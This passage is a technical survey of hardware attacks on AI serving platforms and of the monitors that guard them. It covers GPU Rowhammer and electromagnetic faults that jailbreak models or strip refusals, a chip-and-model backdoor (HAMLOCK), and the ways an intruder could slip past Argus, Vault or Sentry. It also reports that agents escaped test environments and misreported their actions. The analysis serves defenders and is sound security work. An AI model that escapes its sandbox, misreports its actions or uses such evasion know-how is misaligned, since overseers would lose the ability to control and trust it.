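Gloria Z also argues that TEEs could make monitoring and privacy compatible. If the attested software sends every request through a safety filter, an outsider can verify that the filter is in place without reading anyone's conversations. Companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to market their products as private, so they have a commercial reason to fix the remaining problems. Gekker and colleagues similarly argue that a company can use a TEE to commit to strong security in a way others can check.

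Gekker and colleagues write that even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. They don't think TEEs can withstand a sustained attack by a highly capable government. Researchers with physical access to the machine have also broken TEEs. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't properly audit the hardware. An attestation is the chip maker's assurance that its chip behaves as described. That may be enough for a company that rents GPUs, but not for a government that has to rely on a rival country's chips.

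The value of a TEE depends on the attacker. For a performance loss of a few percent, it removes the easiest ways for a curious cloud administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the host's kernel, to copy the weights. A company with a model that governments want to steal should assume that the TEE may fail, and also limit who has physical access to the machines and how fast data can leave them.

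TEEs also hinder integrity monitoring because they shut out defenders along with attackers. If the TEE encrypts its memory, a monitor on an add-in card, such as Copilot, reads only scrambled data and can't distinguish an altered filter from an approved one. Gekker and colleagues list this problem among the obstacles to adoption, since companies are unsure how to investigate an incident when they can't look inside the TEE. An attacker who got into the TEE through a bug in the engine would be hidden from the operator's own tools.

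The checker therefore has to be inside the TEE and send out signed reports, but if it simply ran beside the engine, the same bug might give the attacker control of both. It could instead run in a privileged layer inside the TEE, like the one that hashes inputs in Huang and colleagues' prototype. That layer could also hash the filter's code on a timer and sign its reports with a key that the engine can't read. The weights would still need a similar arrangement on the GPU.

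## Attack experiments against protected memory and its guards

Most of the tests described so far were run by people measuring protections they had built, but other researchers have tried to get past the protections. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium used a DPU, the kind of network card on which NVIDIA runs its Argus monitoring software, to alter a language model's weights in the memory of a running server.

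### Altering weights from a DPU

In the demonstration, a model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan after its platform was altered. In another test, a model on the altered platform told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it. NVIDIA took part, according to Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). CNN reported the demonstration first, in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), and Scripps News also covered it.

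An attacker generally needs a network connection to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. In its report, Eclypsium also warns of subtler changes, according to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026). A coding model might weaken the checks on security certificates or choose an unsafe software library. These are scenarios, not test results, but such changes would be much harder for a user to notice than bad medical advice.

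An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the effect of these protections depends on how operators configure and use them. Both statements can be true. The experiment is evidence only about servers that lack the protections.

Two outside experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said the attacks are fundamentally the same as any others that use DMA. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology called them a fairly general attack path on modern infrastructure and said that solutions have to start much deeper in the stack. Eclypsium sells firmware and hardware protection, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm, but the experts' judgment and NVIDIA's participation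 make the result more convincing.

An IOMMU that confined the DPU to its own network buffers would probably have stopped the attack. A TEE should also stop it, because devices can't access the TEE's private memory. Error-correcting memory wouldn't help, since the hardware stores matching check bits with every write, including a malicious one. A periodic hash check would detect the altered weights on its next pass, provided that the checker doesn't run on the same DPU.

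### A DPU that starts with malware

At the CanSecWest security conference in 2026, Lyakhov and Michael, in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, showed a way to take over the DPU itself. They bypassed UEFI Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 and used the bypass to build the first known DPU bootkit, which is malware that loads before or during the start of the operating system. They then launched a DMA attack from the DPU against the host. (Lyakhov works for Eclypsium, so the two demonstrations aren't fully independent.)

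NVIDIA says UEFI Secure Boot should reject code without a valid signature. It is one of a chain of checks that starts in the DPU's ROM, and NVIDIA states that runtime changes should not be able to interrupt or bypass this root of trust. Lyakhov and Michael's bypass doesn't show that the ROM or the fuses failed, but an attacker needs to break only one check to run malicious software on the card.

An outside verifier might catch the bootkit by requesting the DPU's signed record of what it loaded, if the attacker doesn't control the stage that makes the record. If that fails, a strictly configured IOMMU on the host is the second defence, as it is against Eclypsium's attack.

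### Permission to inspect and permission to rewrite

NVIDIA argues that attackers can't tamper with or bypass the policies that its BlueField DPU enforces, because the DPU's security functions are isolated from the host. This is a good argument if the attacker starts on the host, but it doesn't apply if the attacker starts on the DPU.

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) describes how Argus examines the host's live memory from the DPU, without the host's help. Argus reports new processes, suspicious network connections and the hashes of running programs and their loaded libraries. To do this, the DPU needs access to the memory that holds those programs. If the host gives it unrestricted access, a compromised DPU can rewrite anything it was supposed to inspect and can also report that all the hashes match.

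Blocking the DPU's access to host memory entirely would stop the attack, but it would also stop the monitor from reading that memory. An IOMMU's page tables can store read and write permissions separately, so the host could let the DPU read most of memory but write only to the network buffers. An attacker on the DPU could then still copy prompts and passwords but couldn't patch the output filter.

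As with a write lock, a hypervisor should control those page tables, because an intruder who controlled them through the kernel could hide a rootkit's pages from the DPU. The operator should also have another machine check the DPU's software, since the DPU's own report is weak evidence that its software is intact.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

An IOMMU can block a write from a network card, but a Rowhammer attack flips bits in the target memory without writing to it. Until 2025, researchers had done this only in CPU memory. GPUs use other types of memory. Workstation cards and many cheaper servers have GDDR, while the largest data-centre GPUs have HBM, which is made of stacked memory chips close to the processor.

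GPUHammer, by researchers at the University of Toronto, produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which has GDDR6 memory. According to Eclypsium, the attack reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% by corrupting a few weights. The attacker needs no administrator rights but has to run a program on the same GPU as the model. A tenant on a shared GPU can do that, as can an AI agent with permission to run its own GPU programs, but a customer who only sends prompts normally can't.

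A model that gets almost every answer wrong is easy to notice. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites more worrying work, in which at most 25 chosen bit flips could jailbreak language models. In the 1 TB model of the earlier example, such an attack would change at most 25 of the million blocks. A sampled check of 10,000 blocks would find the change only about 22% of the time, while a full hash would certainly find it.

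GPUHammer could flip only about 16 bits per gigabyte, or roughly one in 540 million. Error-correcting memory, which repairs single flips, was therefore enough to stop it. But error correction is optional on these cards, takes up 6.25% of the memory, and slows programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

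### From a flipped bit to the whole server

In April 2026, three new attacks targeted the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, so a flipped bit can make a program's address point to someone else's memory. An attacker who gains control of a page table can also map the weights as writable, which bypasses any read-only setting in the original table.

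Two teams independently published GDDRHammer and GeForge. Schneier (2026) explains in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that both attacks spread from the GPU to the server's main memory and can take over the whole machine. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000, and its demonstration on the 3060 ended with root access to the host. Both attacks require the IOMMU to be off, which Schneier describes as the default in BIOS settings. An operator could therefore have kept either attack from reaching main memory by turning the IOMMU on, but the attacker would still have controlled the GPU.

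GPUBreach, published a day later, gained root access with the IOMMU on. The GPU's driver runs in the host's kernel and has to let the GPU write to some of its buffers, so the IOMMU correctly permits those writes. Lin and colleagues used the compromised GPU to change data in these buffers, and the driver used that data without the checks needed to guard against a malicious GPU. Carefully checking everything the GPU sends would block this last step.

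The attack's effects on the GPU matter just as much for a serving platform. Lin and colleagues changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and model accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so a full hash of them would still have matched. A hash of the library in GPU memory would have revealed the change, unless the attacker had also altered the program that computes the hash. In other tests, the attack copied secret cryptographic keys and a language model's weights, which no lock or hash could have prevented.

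GPUBreach needs error correction to be off and unified memory, a feature that moves data automatically between the GPU and main memory, to be in use. Lin and colleagues didn't establish whether NVIDIA's confidential computing would stop it. They suggest that the driver keep page tables away from users' data, so that nobody can hammer the neighbouring rows. A MAC on each page table entry would be a stronger defence because the GPU could reject an altered entry before using it.

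### How error correction failed

NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence against these attacks. In September 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that error correction isn't enough on the cards they tested. Their attack flips far more bits than the earlier ones, and some of those flips are close enough together to defeat the error correction. The table compares the five attacks on the A6000, using each paper's own count.

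| Attack | Flips per GB | Reaches main memory with the IOMMU on? | Works with error correction on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Doesn't attempt it | No |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes, with a triple flip | Yes |

On the A5000, GPUThor reached about 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, or one bit in 23,000. The best attacks on ordinary DDR4 memory have reached 550,000 per gigabyte, so GPU memory no longer looks much safer than DDR4.

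The cards appear to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, using a code that, as is usual, can correct one bit flip and detect two. Three flips can look the same as one to the hardware, which then "corrects" a fourth bit, reports the data as good, and passes on the damaged data. On an A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the card could detect but not correct, and one that it silently accepted.

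Detected errors also do damage, because each one stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error an hour, and estimate that a cloud server would lose 5.5 hours of service a day if each recovery took 18 minutes. Error correction protected the data's integrity but made the service less available, much as a watchdog that fails closed would.

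Programs can also keep using the damaged data for about 10 ms after the card detects a double flip. That was long enough for the researchers to get root on a host with the IOMMU off. With the silent triple flip, they got root even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days on a card they had to themselves, although the final step took less than two minutes. A tenant with a short rental may not get that much time on one card, but an intruder on a company's own server might.

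Operators can use the error-correction hardware as an alarm, because a sudden rise in corrected errors could reveal an attack while the attacker is still looking for useful bits. But Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that a silent error doesn't trigger the replacement of a damaged row. They recommend stronger codes, memory chips that count how often a program opens each row, and integrity checks on the memory itself. These defenses also add overhead, most of which nobody has yet measured on GPUs.

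### Cards without known flips

GPUThor worked on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which all use GDDR6 memory and belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation from 2020. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. However, they tested only 1 GB of memory on each, and a different access pattern might succeed.

The A30 was the only card with HBM in these tests. They didn't include the A100, the H100 or the newer data-centre GPUs that run the largest models, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for an AI company. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected. Newer memory corrects some errors inside the chip, which should make attacks harder, though similar correction hasn't prevented attacks on DDR5. From the A100 onwards, server GPUs can confine a detected error to the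 program that triggered it, which would make it harder for an attacker to shut down other customers' work but wouldn't stop a triple flip that goes undetected.

A platform's filters may be more exposed than its main model. Llama Guard 3 takes up about 16 GB, so it would fit on a 24 GB A5000. An operator might reasonably put the large model on the newest GPUs and the filter on a cheaper card, which would leave the filter on the hardware with the worst test results. The risk is small if the card runs only the filter and nobody else can start programs on it, but sharing the card with an agent's workspace would be a mistake.

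### Electromagnetic pulses and encrypted memory

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *FATCAT*, used electromagnetic pulses to change the behaviour of models on two small NVIDIA computers for robots and other devices, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Jetson AGX Thor. An attacker doesn't need a password or any software running on the target, but does need physical access and has to remove the heatsink or enclosure. The jailbreak tests used laboratory equipment, although a setup costing under $1,000 also caused faults on the Orin.

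The researchers assumed a device that starts only signed software, guards the weights on its disk, and encrypts its main memory. The attack still worked because the encryption has no integrity check. If a pulse damages an encrypted block, the hardware decrypts it to 16 random bytes and passes them to the model. This is slightly safer than Naskar's Tessera design, in which an attacker can flip exactly the bits they want, but random damage was enough for the attack to succeed.

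On the Thor, one pulse while the weights were loading could disable part of a single layer. This cut a one-billion-parameter Llama model's refusals from 98 of 100 harmful requests to between 23 and 35, depending on the run, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only one percentage point. A Gemma model of the same size went from 93 refusals to 47 with no loss on that test. An operator who checked only how well the models answered ordinary questions would not have noticed the attack. An AI model judged the answers, and a second one counted somewhat more refusals after the attack but agreed that the drop was large.

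Pulses during inference had a briefer effect. On the Orin, Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 97% of the harmful prompts within 50 attempts per prompt. On the Thor, where the researchers timed the pulses less precisely, it did so for 34%. They also disturbed the model that controlled a robot arm, and in one case the arm lunged at a hand reaching into its workspace. A fault during start-up could make the arm move dangerously until someone shut it down.

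### What periodic hashing would have caught

Horvath and colleagues recommend regularly hashing the weights in memory and keeping the reference hashes in secure storage. The device could compute the weight hashes on a schedule or when idle. To save time, it could check only the layers that matter most for refusals.

Checking the weights in memory would detect damage that occurs during loading, because the altered weights stay there until the next restart. It wouldn't detect a pulse that corrupts data on its way to the processor, since the stored weights may be intact before and after the pulse. To defend against such a pulse, the hardware could check each piece of data as it arrives, the device could perform important operations twice and compare the results, or an electromagnetic sensor could reset the chip.

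The reference hash has to come from a trusted machine that has converted the weights to the same compact format. If the device instead hashed its own memory after loading, it would accept damaged weights as correct. HyperGuard's start-up hashes have the same weakness.

For models this small, checking only selected layers seems to save too little time to justify the risk. Damage to any of several layers substantially reduced Gemma's refusals, and an attacker could choose one that the device doesn't check. A model with a billion parameters takes up about 1 GB at 8 bits per parameter. The example checker could hash all of it in a tenth of a second, though a small board would probably be slower.

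A much simpler rule could have caught many of these faults. In the compact format, the weights of each matrix share one scale factor, which is normally between 0.0003 and 0.0006 in the Gemma matrices that the researchers attacked. In all twelve cases in which they disabled a matrix, the damaged factor was at least ten trillion. A loader that refused to start with any factor above 1 would have rejected all twelve. This check would miss subtler changes, so it could supplement a hash but not replace it.

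Error-correcting memory would offer some resistance, but Horvath and colleagues warn that a concentrated pulse often flips several neighbouring bits at once. They also point out that a separate filter on the same board could be vulnerable to the same attack. The immediate risk to a data centre is lower because an attacker would have to reach the board and open it up.

### A backdoor in both the model and the chip

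The hashes described so far cover only data, but a chip's circuits also affect the model's answers. Researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida exploited this in HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between the model and the chip. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the attack assumes that someone at the chip's designer or manufacturer knows the model's weights and can alter them.

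The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they respond strongly to a secret trigger in an image. This change alone barely affects the model's answers. A small malicious circuit in the chip detects the response, and another pushes the model toward the answer the attacker wants. In the simplest version, the model mislabeled every image with the trigger, across four sets of test images. Without the malicious circuits, it mislabeled less than 1% of them. Accuracy on normal images fell by a few percent at most.

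Two programs that look for backdoors in models found nothing, because the model on its own has no harmful behaviour. Retraining didn't remove the backdoor either. According to chip design software, the circuits added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area, which could be hard to distinguish from normal manufacturing variation.

A hash might expose the altered weights if the owner has a clean copy to compare them with and computes the hash on another chip. The malicious chip could be designed to return the expected value. If the owner's reference copy was already altered, the hashes would match and the circuits would remain hidden. Attestation wouldn't reveal them either, because it also relies on an honest chip.

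Swarup Bhunia, who co-wrote HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security that an effective defence would inspect the finished chip and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it runs. But in HAMLOCK's tests, existing detectors that examine a model's activations did about as well as random guessing. A runtime monitor would need better methods and, preferably, its own chip from another manufacturer.

Re-running a sample of requests on a different type of chip could also help, because the second chip wouldn't contain the circuits. But at the sampling rate in the earlier example, a backdoor that rarely fires could go unnoticed for months. HAMLOCK's published tests cover only image classifiers. Bhunia expects the method to work on language models too, and his team is studying that.

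### Physical attacks on TEEs

Horvath and colleagues damaged encrypted memory without reading it. Three papers from 2025 describe attacks that went further and broke the protection of server TEEs, using a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. An attacker must install the board in the server, so the threat comes from technicians, suppliers and anyone else who can open the machine.

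*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used a custom board that cost about $50 to build. The board stayed inactive during the start-up checks and later redirected some of the processor's memory requests. On servers with Intel's SGX, this let the researchers read and change data inside the TEE. On AMD's SEV-SNP, it let them pass off an altered virtual machine as an approved one. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) only observed the memory traffic, but still recovered the key that an SGX server uses to sign its attestations. Both experiments used DDR4 memory.

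In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) attacked the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted keys from Intel and AMD servers and used them to forge attestations. They also showed that a dishonest operator could falsely claim that NVIDIA's confidential computing protected a workload. An owner who relies on an attestation when releasing model weights could therefore send them to an unprotected machine.

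These TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. They also lack a hash tree that would let the processor detect old or misplaced data. Earlier versions of SGX had such a tree, but it was practical only for small amounts of memory. Intel and AMD consider this type of physical attack out of scope for their TEEs, and NVIDIA makes a similar exception.

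Locked racks and inspections of new servers are the best defences for now. The owner of the weights can also keep a list of the individual chips in its own guarded buildings and refuse attestations from any others. This would stop someone from using a key extracted at home to impersonate a data centre. A technician who had tampered with a server inside one of the buildings could still get past this check, because the server's chips would be on the list.

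The table compares the attacks with four of the protections. The entries for memory encryption include the access rules of a TEE. "Unknown" means these experiments don't settle the question.

| Attack | IOMMU | Error-correcting memory | Timed hash of the weights | Memory encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclypsium's DPU attack and the DPU bootkit | Blocks access to the host if set strictly | No effect | Finds altered weights if the checker isn't on the DPU | Should block it in a TEE |
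| GPUHammer | No effect | Corrects the flips | Finds lasting flips | Unknown |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | Protects main memory but not the GPU | Corrects the flips | Misses altered page tables | Unknown |
| GPUBreach | Fails | Corrects the flips | Misses the altered library | Unknown |
| GPUThor | Fails after a triple flip | Fails | Misses altered page tables | Unknown |
| FATCAT | No effect | May fail against several flips at once | Finds lasting damage, misses brief faults | Fails without an integrity check |
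| HAMLOCK | No effect | No effect | May find the altered weights, misses the circuits | No effect |
| Boards between processor and memory | No effect | No effect | Doesn't stop theft of keys or weights | Fails |

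## Products, field surveys and incidents

Eclypsium's attack worked because a DPU can reach a server's main memory on its own. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus uses the same ability to monitor AI servers, much as Copilot did from its add-in card in 2004. Nearly all the published information about how well Argus and its companion products work comes from NVIDIA. Most of the outside evidence concerns the management hardware and monitoring software around them, and much of it is worrying.

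### How Argus inspects a server

NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes an inspection that works roughly like this:

1. The DPU loads a map of the host's kernel, which shows how the kernel lays out its data.
2. It reads selected parts of main memory by DMA, including the kernel's records of running programs.
3. It decodes the bytes into lists of processes, threads, open files, network connections and memory areas.
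4. It compares the hashes of running programs and their libraries with a list of approved ones.
5. A policy engine drops whatever is irrelevant and reports the rest as events, which are for information, or as alerts.
6. Argus waits for a set time and starts again.

NVIDIA uses the map to address the semantic gap. In the version the guide covers, if Argus doesn't recognise a server, an administrator has to build the map by hand and rebuild it after every kernel update. NVIDIA says Argus now identifies the Linux version and chooses the map itself. It also says Argus learns what is normal for a container, which is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. Containers started from the same package should behave alike, so Argus can flag one that opens an unusual file or connection.

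If the output filter runs in a container and the operator has given Argus the approved hashes, Argus raises a high-severity alert when an intruder replaces the filter with another program. It does the same when someone starts the approved program with the wrong options, so it would catch an intruder who restarted the filter with a looser threshold. Argus also reports hidden processes and memory that becomes executable while a program is running.

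Argus would probably not detect an intruder who changed the threshold inside the running filter. According to NVIDIA, Argus protects privacy by extracting information only from kernel structures, but the threshold is in the filter's own memory. The guide also describes the hashes as hashes of the executable files. If that is literally true, an attacker with kernel privileges could patch the filter's code in memory without changing its hash.

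Argus can miss transient tampering too. The guide lists a single setting for the delay between scans, with no option for random spacing. Argus also stops at a configurable maximum number of processes, so an intruder might start thousands of harmless ones to hide a malicious one. That would at least produce a message that Argus had reached its limit, but Argus sends its reports to an outside system only if someone turns that feature on.

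### The access that Argus needs

NVIDIA's instructions for Argus don't use the IOMMU to restrict what the DPU can write. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, a newer deployment page, tells operators of servers without virtual machines to turn the IOMMU off or put it in passthrough mode. Inside a virtual machine, passthrough is the only option. In passthrough mode, devices that the host itself uses can generally read and write all of the host's memory.

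An operator who follows these instructions gains a monitor but loses the protection that would probably have stopped Eclypsium's attack. Many servers already use passthrough because it is faster, and Argus adds little new exposure on those. On a server with a strict IOMMU, the operator gives up protection against the DPU to gain protection against the host, which may be worthwhile if agents run on the host and few people can reach the DPU.

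NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a deployment meant to protect the DPU from an untrusted host. The host sees an ordinary network card and can't reach the software that manages the DPU. Administrators manage the DPU through a separate network and the DPU's own BMC. This makes it harder for an intruder to get from the host to the monitor, but it adds the DPU's BMC to the trusted computing base.

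Argus now supports a wider range of servers. The older guide covers Linux on x86 processors and testing with one hypervisor. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.2.0* adds two more hypervisors and trial support for NVIDIA's Arm-based servers.

### Vault and access to files

Argus can report that a strange program is running, but it doesn't stop that program from opening the weights file. On 31 May, NVIDIA (2026) announced DOCA Vault, which is meant to prevent that.

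With Vault, the DPU presents networked storage to the server as if it were a local drive. The server uses its ordinary storage drivers, but every request passes through the DPU. NVIDIA explains that Vault uses information from Argus about the requesting process to decide whether it may open, read or write the file. The operator could let the inference engine read the weights and refuse every other process, including those run by an agent that has gained root access. Vault can also restrict which programs may start and prevent the creation of new files.

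NVIDIA says Vault keeps enforcing its policy even if the host's operating system is compromised. This is plausible for the decision itself, which takes place on the DPU. But the decision depends on which process made the request, and Argus gets that from the host kernel's records. An attacker who controls the kernel might edit those records to make another program look like the engine. It would be easier to take over the real engine and have it read the file, or to copy the weights from memory after the engine has loaded them. Vault's clearest benefit is therefore against intruders and agents who don't control the kernel or the engine.

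NVIDIA also says its security software can enforce file and network rules at up to 800 gigabits per second. At that speed, loading a 1 TB model would take 10 seconds, so Vault needn't slow a restart much. NVIDIA reports threat detection up to 1,000 times faster than software-only tools that likewise run nothing on the host, but doesn't describe the test behind that number.

### Sentry, a gateway between an agent and its model

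Argus and Vault cover programs and files. On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, a design for controlling AI agents that adds a monitor for the messages between an agent and its model. The reason given in *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) is that agents at several AI companies had escaped from test environments, and some had misreported what they did.

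The platform has two layers. OpenShell is open-source software that runs on the server's main processor and keeps each agent in a sandbox, a workspace with rules about the files, programs and networks the agent may use. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 DPU as a second line of defence if an agent gets out of the sandbox.

An agent's program usually runs on a different machine from its model. It sends the model a prompt, receives a reply that may call for a command, runs the command and sends back the result. In NVIDIA's rack design, the DPU sits on the agent server's only path to the model, so all these messages pass through it. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the gateway that handles them, DOCA Tower, which inspects traffic in both directions. An AI-generated summary above the article adds that Tower decrypts the traffic and checks requests against the operator's rules. Sentry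 combines Tower's inspection with information from Argus, so a rule can depend both on the request and on whether the agent's software still matches its approved hashes. Other AI models can check for changes in the agent's behaviour before or after a message goes through.

When Sentry finds a violation, it can block a request or cut the agent off. Without new replies from the model, the agent can't choose its next step. But a script the agent has already started may not need the model, so quarantine also has to cut the script's network connections or stop the script.

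Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds. NVIDIA presumably measures that time from when Sentry recognises the violation. A fixed rule such as "no connections to this address" can block a message before it leaves the server, but a classifier that reads messages after they have gone through may detect a violation too late to prevent the first harmful act.

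Sentry also can't block traffic that bypasses the BlueField-4 DPU. WWT, a company that builds data-centre systems, notes that InfiniBand, a fast network used to connect servers for training, goes through other network cards. Argus still gathers some information about that traffic from the host's memory.

OpenShell was available at the September launch. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) described Sentry as part of a reference design that requires supported hardware. On 21 October, NVIDIA presented a fuller version called the OpenShell Reference Architecture and said it was available immediately. According to Help Net Security, the banks BBVA and Santander are exploring it. NVIDIA says Sentry can let a system run up to 20% more agents.

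There appear to be no published independent tests of Argus, Vault or Sentry. In *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA"), the German technology site Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably recognise and prevent all unwanted behaviour, and notes that one company supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that watches them. A flaw in code that the two share could affect both. The DPU bootkit that Lyakhov and Michael demonstrated was for the BlueField-3, an earlier model than the one Sentry uses, and nobody seems to have reported whether a similar attack works on the newer card.

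A useful test would give attackers root access on the host and measure how many of their changes Argus reports, how long it takes to report them, and how many false alarms it raises in a month of normal operation.

### Huawei's monitor in the BMC

Huawei puts its monitor in the BMC instead of a network card. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes the design for servers with its Kunpeng processors. The BMC receives power before the main processor, so it can check the start-up firmware and boot loader before the processor runs anything. It then extends the checks to the kernel, drivers and a measurement program on the host, and compares each result with a stored value.

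While the server is running, the measurement program collects information about the system and reports it to the BMC. If something doesn't match, the BMC can stop a process, block a driver from loading, disable a processor core or restart the server. The Kunpeng design can therefore do more about a problem than Argus, which by itself mostly reports it.

Huawei's BMC seems to monitor a running server less reliably than Argus, which reads the host's memory directly. The BMC relies at least partly on a program inside the host's operating system. Huawei also measures that program, but an attacker who controls the kernel could still show it clean copies of the altered memory.

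Huawei helped create openEuler, a version of Linux with its own runtime measurement tool. Huawei doesn't say that the Kunpeng program is based on this tool, but the tool's documented limits show what host-based measurement can miss. According to openEuler's *Dynamic Integrity Measurement (DIM)*, the tool misses transient tampering, can't measure code that exists only in memory and didn't come from a file, and flags legitimate live patches as attacks. An inference engine that compiles GPU code as it runs might cause both false alarms and gaps in what the tool can measure.

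The other concern is the BMC itself, a frequent target. Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture* says that the security functions run on their own core, which starts before the one running the BMC's ordinary remote-administration services. The separation should help if an intruder finds a bug in the web login. The design also needs no add-in card, which makes the monitor cheaper to install than a DPU. Huawei's *System Protection Application for Foundation Model Appliances* applies the design to servers that run large AI models and also encrypts the models with the customer's own keys. All of this is Huawei's account of its own product. Huawei also reports a security certification under a Chinese industry framework, so someone else has presumably assessed the design, but that isn't the same as a published attack test.

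### GPU memory and encrypted memory

NVIDIA's documentation describes Argus reading the host's memory but doesn't describe it reading GPU memory, where the weights are. The hardware may allow this, since network cards can read an AI chip's memory by DMA if the software permits it. But a monitor would also need to know where the engine had put each layer and in what format. For now, an operator should assume that Argus doesn't check weights in use. It could still report a substituted GPU library on the host, if the host loads the library as an ordinary file.

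Argus can't usefully read a TEE's memory either, for the same reason that Copilot's card couldn't. The settings that Argus and TEEs need may also conflict. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* has the host check that the IOMMU and memory encryption are in the expected state before it starts a confidential virtual machine. On AMD servers, Linux doesn't normally support SEV-SNP with the IOMMU off or in passthrough mode, the two settings Argus accepts. The operator would probably have to choose between Argus and confidential virtual machines for each server.

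The choice depends on whom the owner of the model or data trusts. If a company rents a server and puts its model in a TEE, the cloud provider can't read the weights, but it also can't see if an agent has exploited a bug, taken over the kernel inside the TEE and altered the filter. If the company leaves the memory unencrypted, the provider can run Argus and might spot the change, but a dishonest employee could use the same access to copy the weights.

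One solution is for software inside the TEE to take the measurements and send only the results outside. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* adapts a Linux feature that hashes files as the system uses them. Intel's protected virtual machines have four registers like the one in measured boot, and the kernel adds the combined value of the file hashes to one of them. The hardware includes that register in its signed attestation. If an intruder's first program is a file that the kernel measures, the file's hash is in the register before the program runs, and taking over the kernel afterwards doesn't remove it. An intruder who got in through the engine's memory, without running a new file, might leave no trace there.

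*PDRIMA* (2025) adds repeated checks to the same idea. It is designed for phones and small devices with Arm's TrustZone, where most defences either stop after start-up or monitor the ordinary operating system and show little of the activity inside the TEE. One component inside the TEE measures the TEE's kernel, applications and most important system calls, then repeats the measurements on a timer. Another sends the results to a remote verifier. A server TEE could use the same design if the measuring code ran in a more privileged layer than the kernel.

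A gateway such as Sentry doesn't depend on reading memory, but it runs into the same conflict because it has to read the messages. If a user encrypts a prompt so that only an attested server can open it, as in Apple's PCC, the gateway can't read it. If the gateway decrypts the messages, whoever controls the DPU can read every prompt. The user would then want an attestation from the DPU as well as from the server.

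| Arrangement | What the server's operator can read | Who could notice a compromised kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory with a DPU monitor | Prompts, replies and weights | The DPU, from outside |
| TEE with attestation at launch only | Little, unless someone breaks the TEE | Nobody after launch |
| TEE with measurements from inside | Little, unless someone breaks the TEE | Whoever checks the reports, if the measuring code survives |
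| Agents in ordinary memory, model in a TEE | The agents' prompts and replies, but not the weights | The DPU for the agents' server, internal reports for the model's |

The split arrangement in the last row seems the most sensible for a company that runs agents on rented machines. The agents' server runs unpredictable programs and most needs outside inspection. The model's server does one job with approved software, so it needs an outside monitor less and secrecy more. NVIDIA's rack design already puts the two on different machines.

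### How exposed the management controllers are

In August 2026, HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in BMCs and similar devices at the DEF CON conference. Network World reports that they affect products from eight vendors and that most had no patch at the time. An attacker can exploit several of them without a password and end up running code on the server itself.

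Moore also measured how many such devices are reachable from the public internet. The scan used IPMI, an old protocol for remote server management, and covered the whole IPv4 address range. Moore combined the results with records from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. About 51,000 devices responded. Between 23,000 and 25,000 of them returned a password hash, which an attacker can try to crack offline, to anyone who requested it.

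The new vulnerabilities raised the share of internet-facing devices that were trivial to break into from about 8% to 21%, or nearly 11,000 devices if that share applies to all 51,000. On companies' internal networks, the share of devices that an attacker could enter without cracking a password rose from about 12% to one in three.

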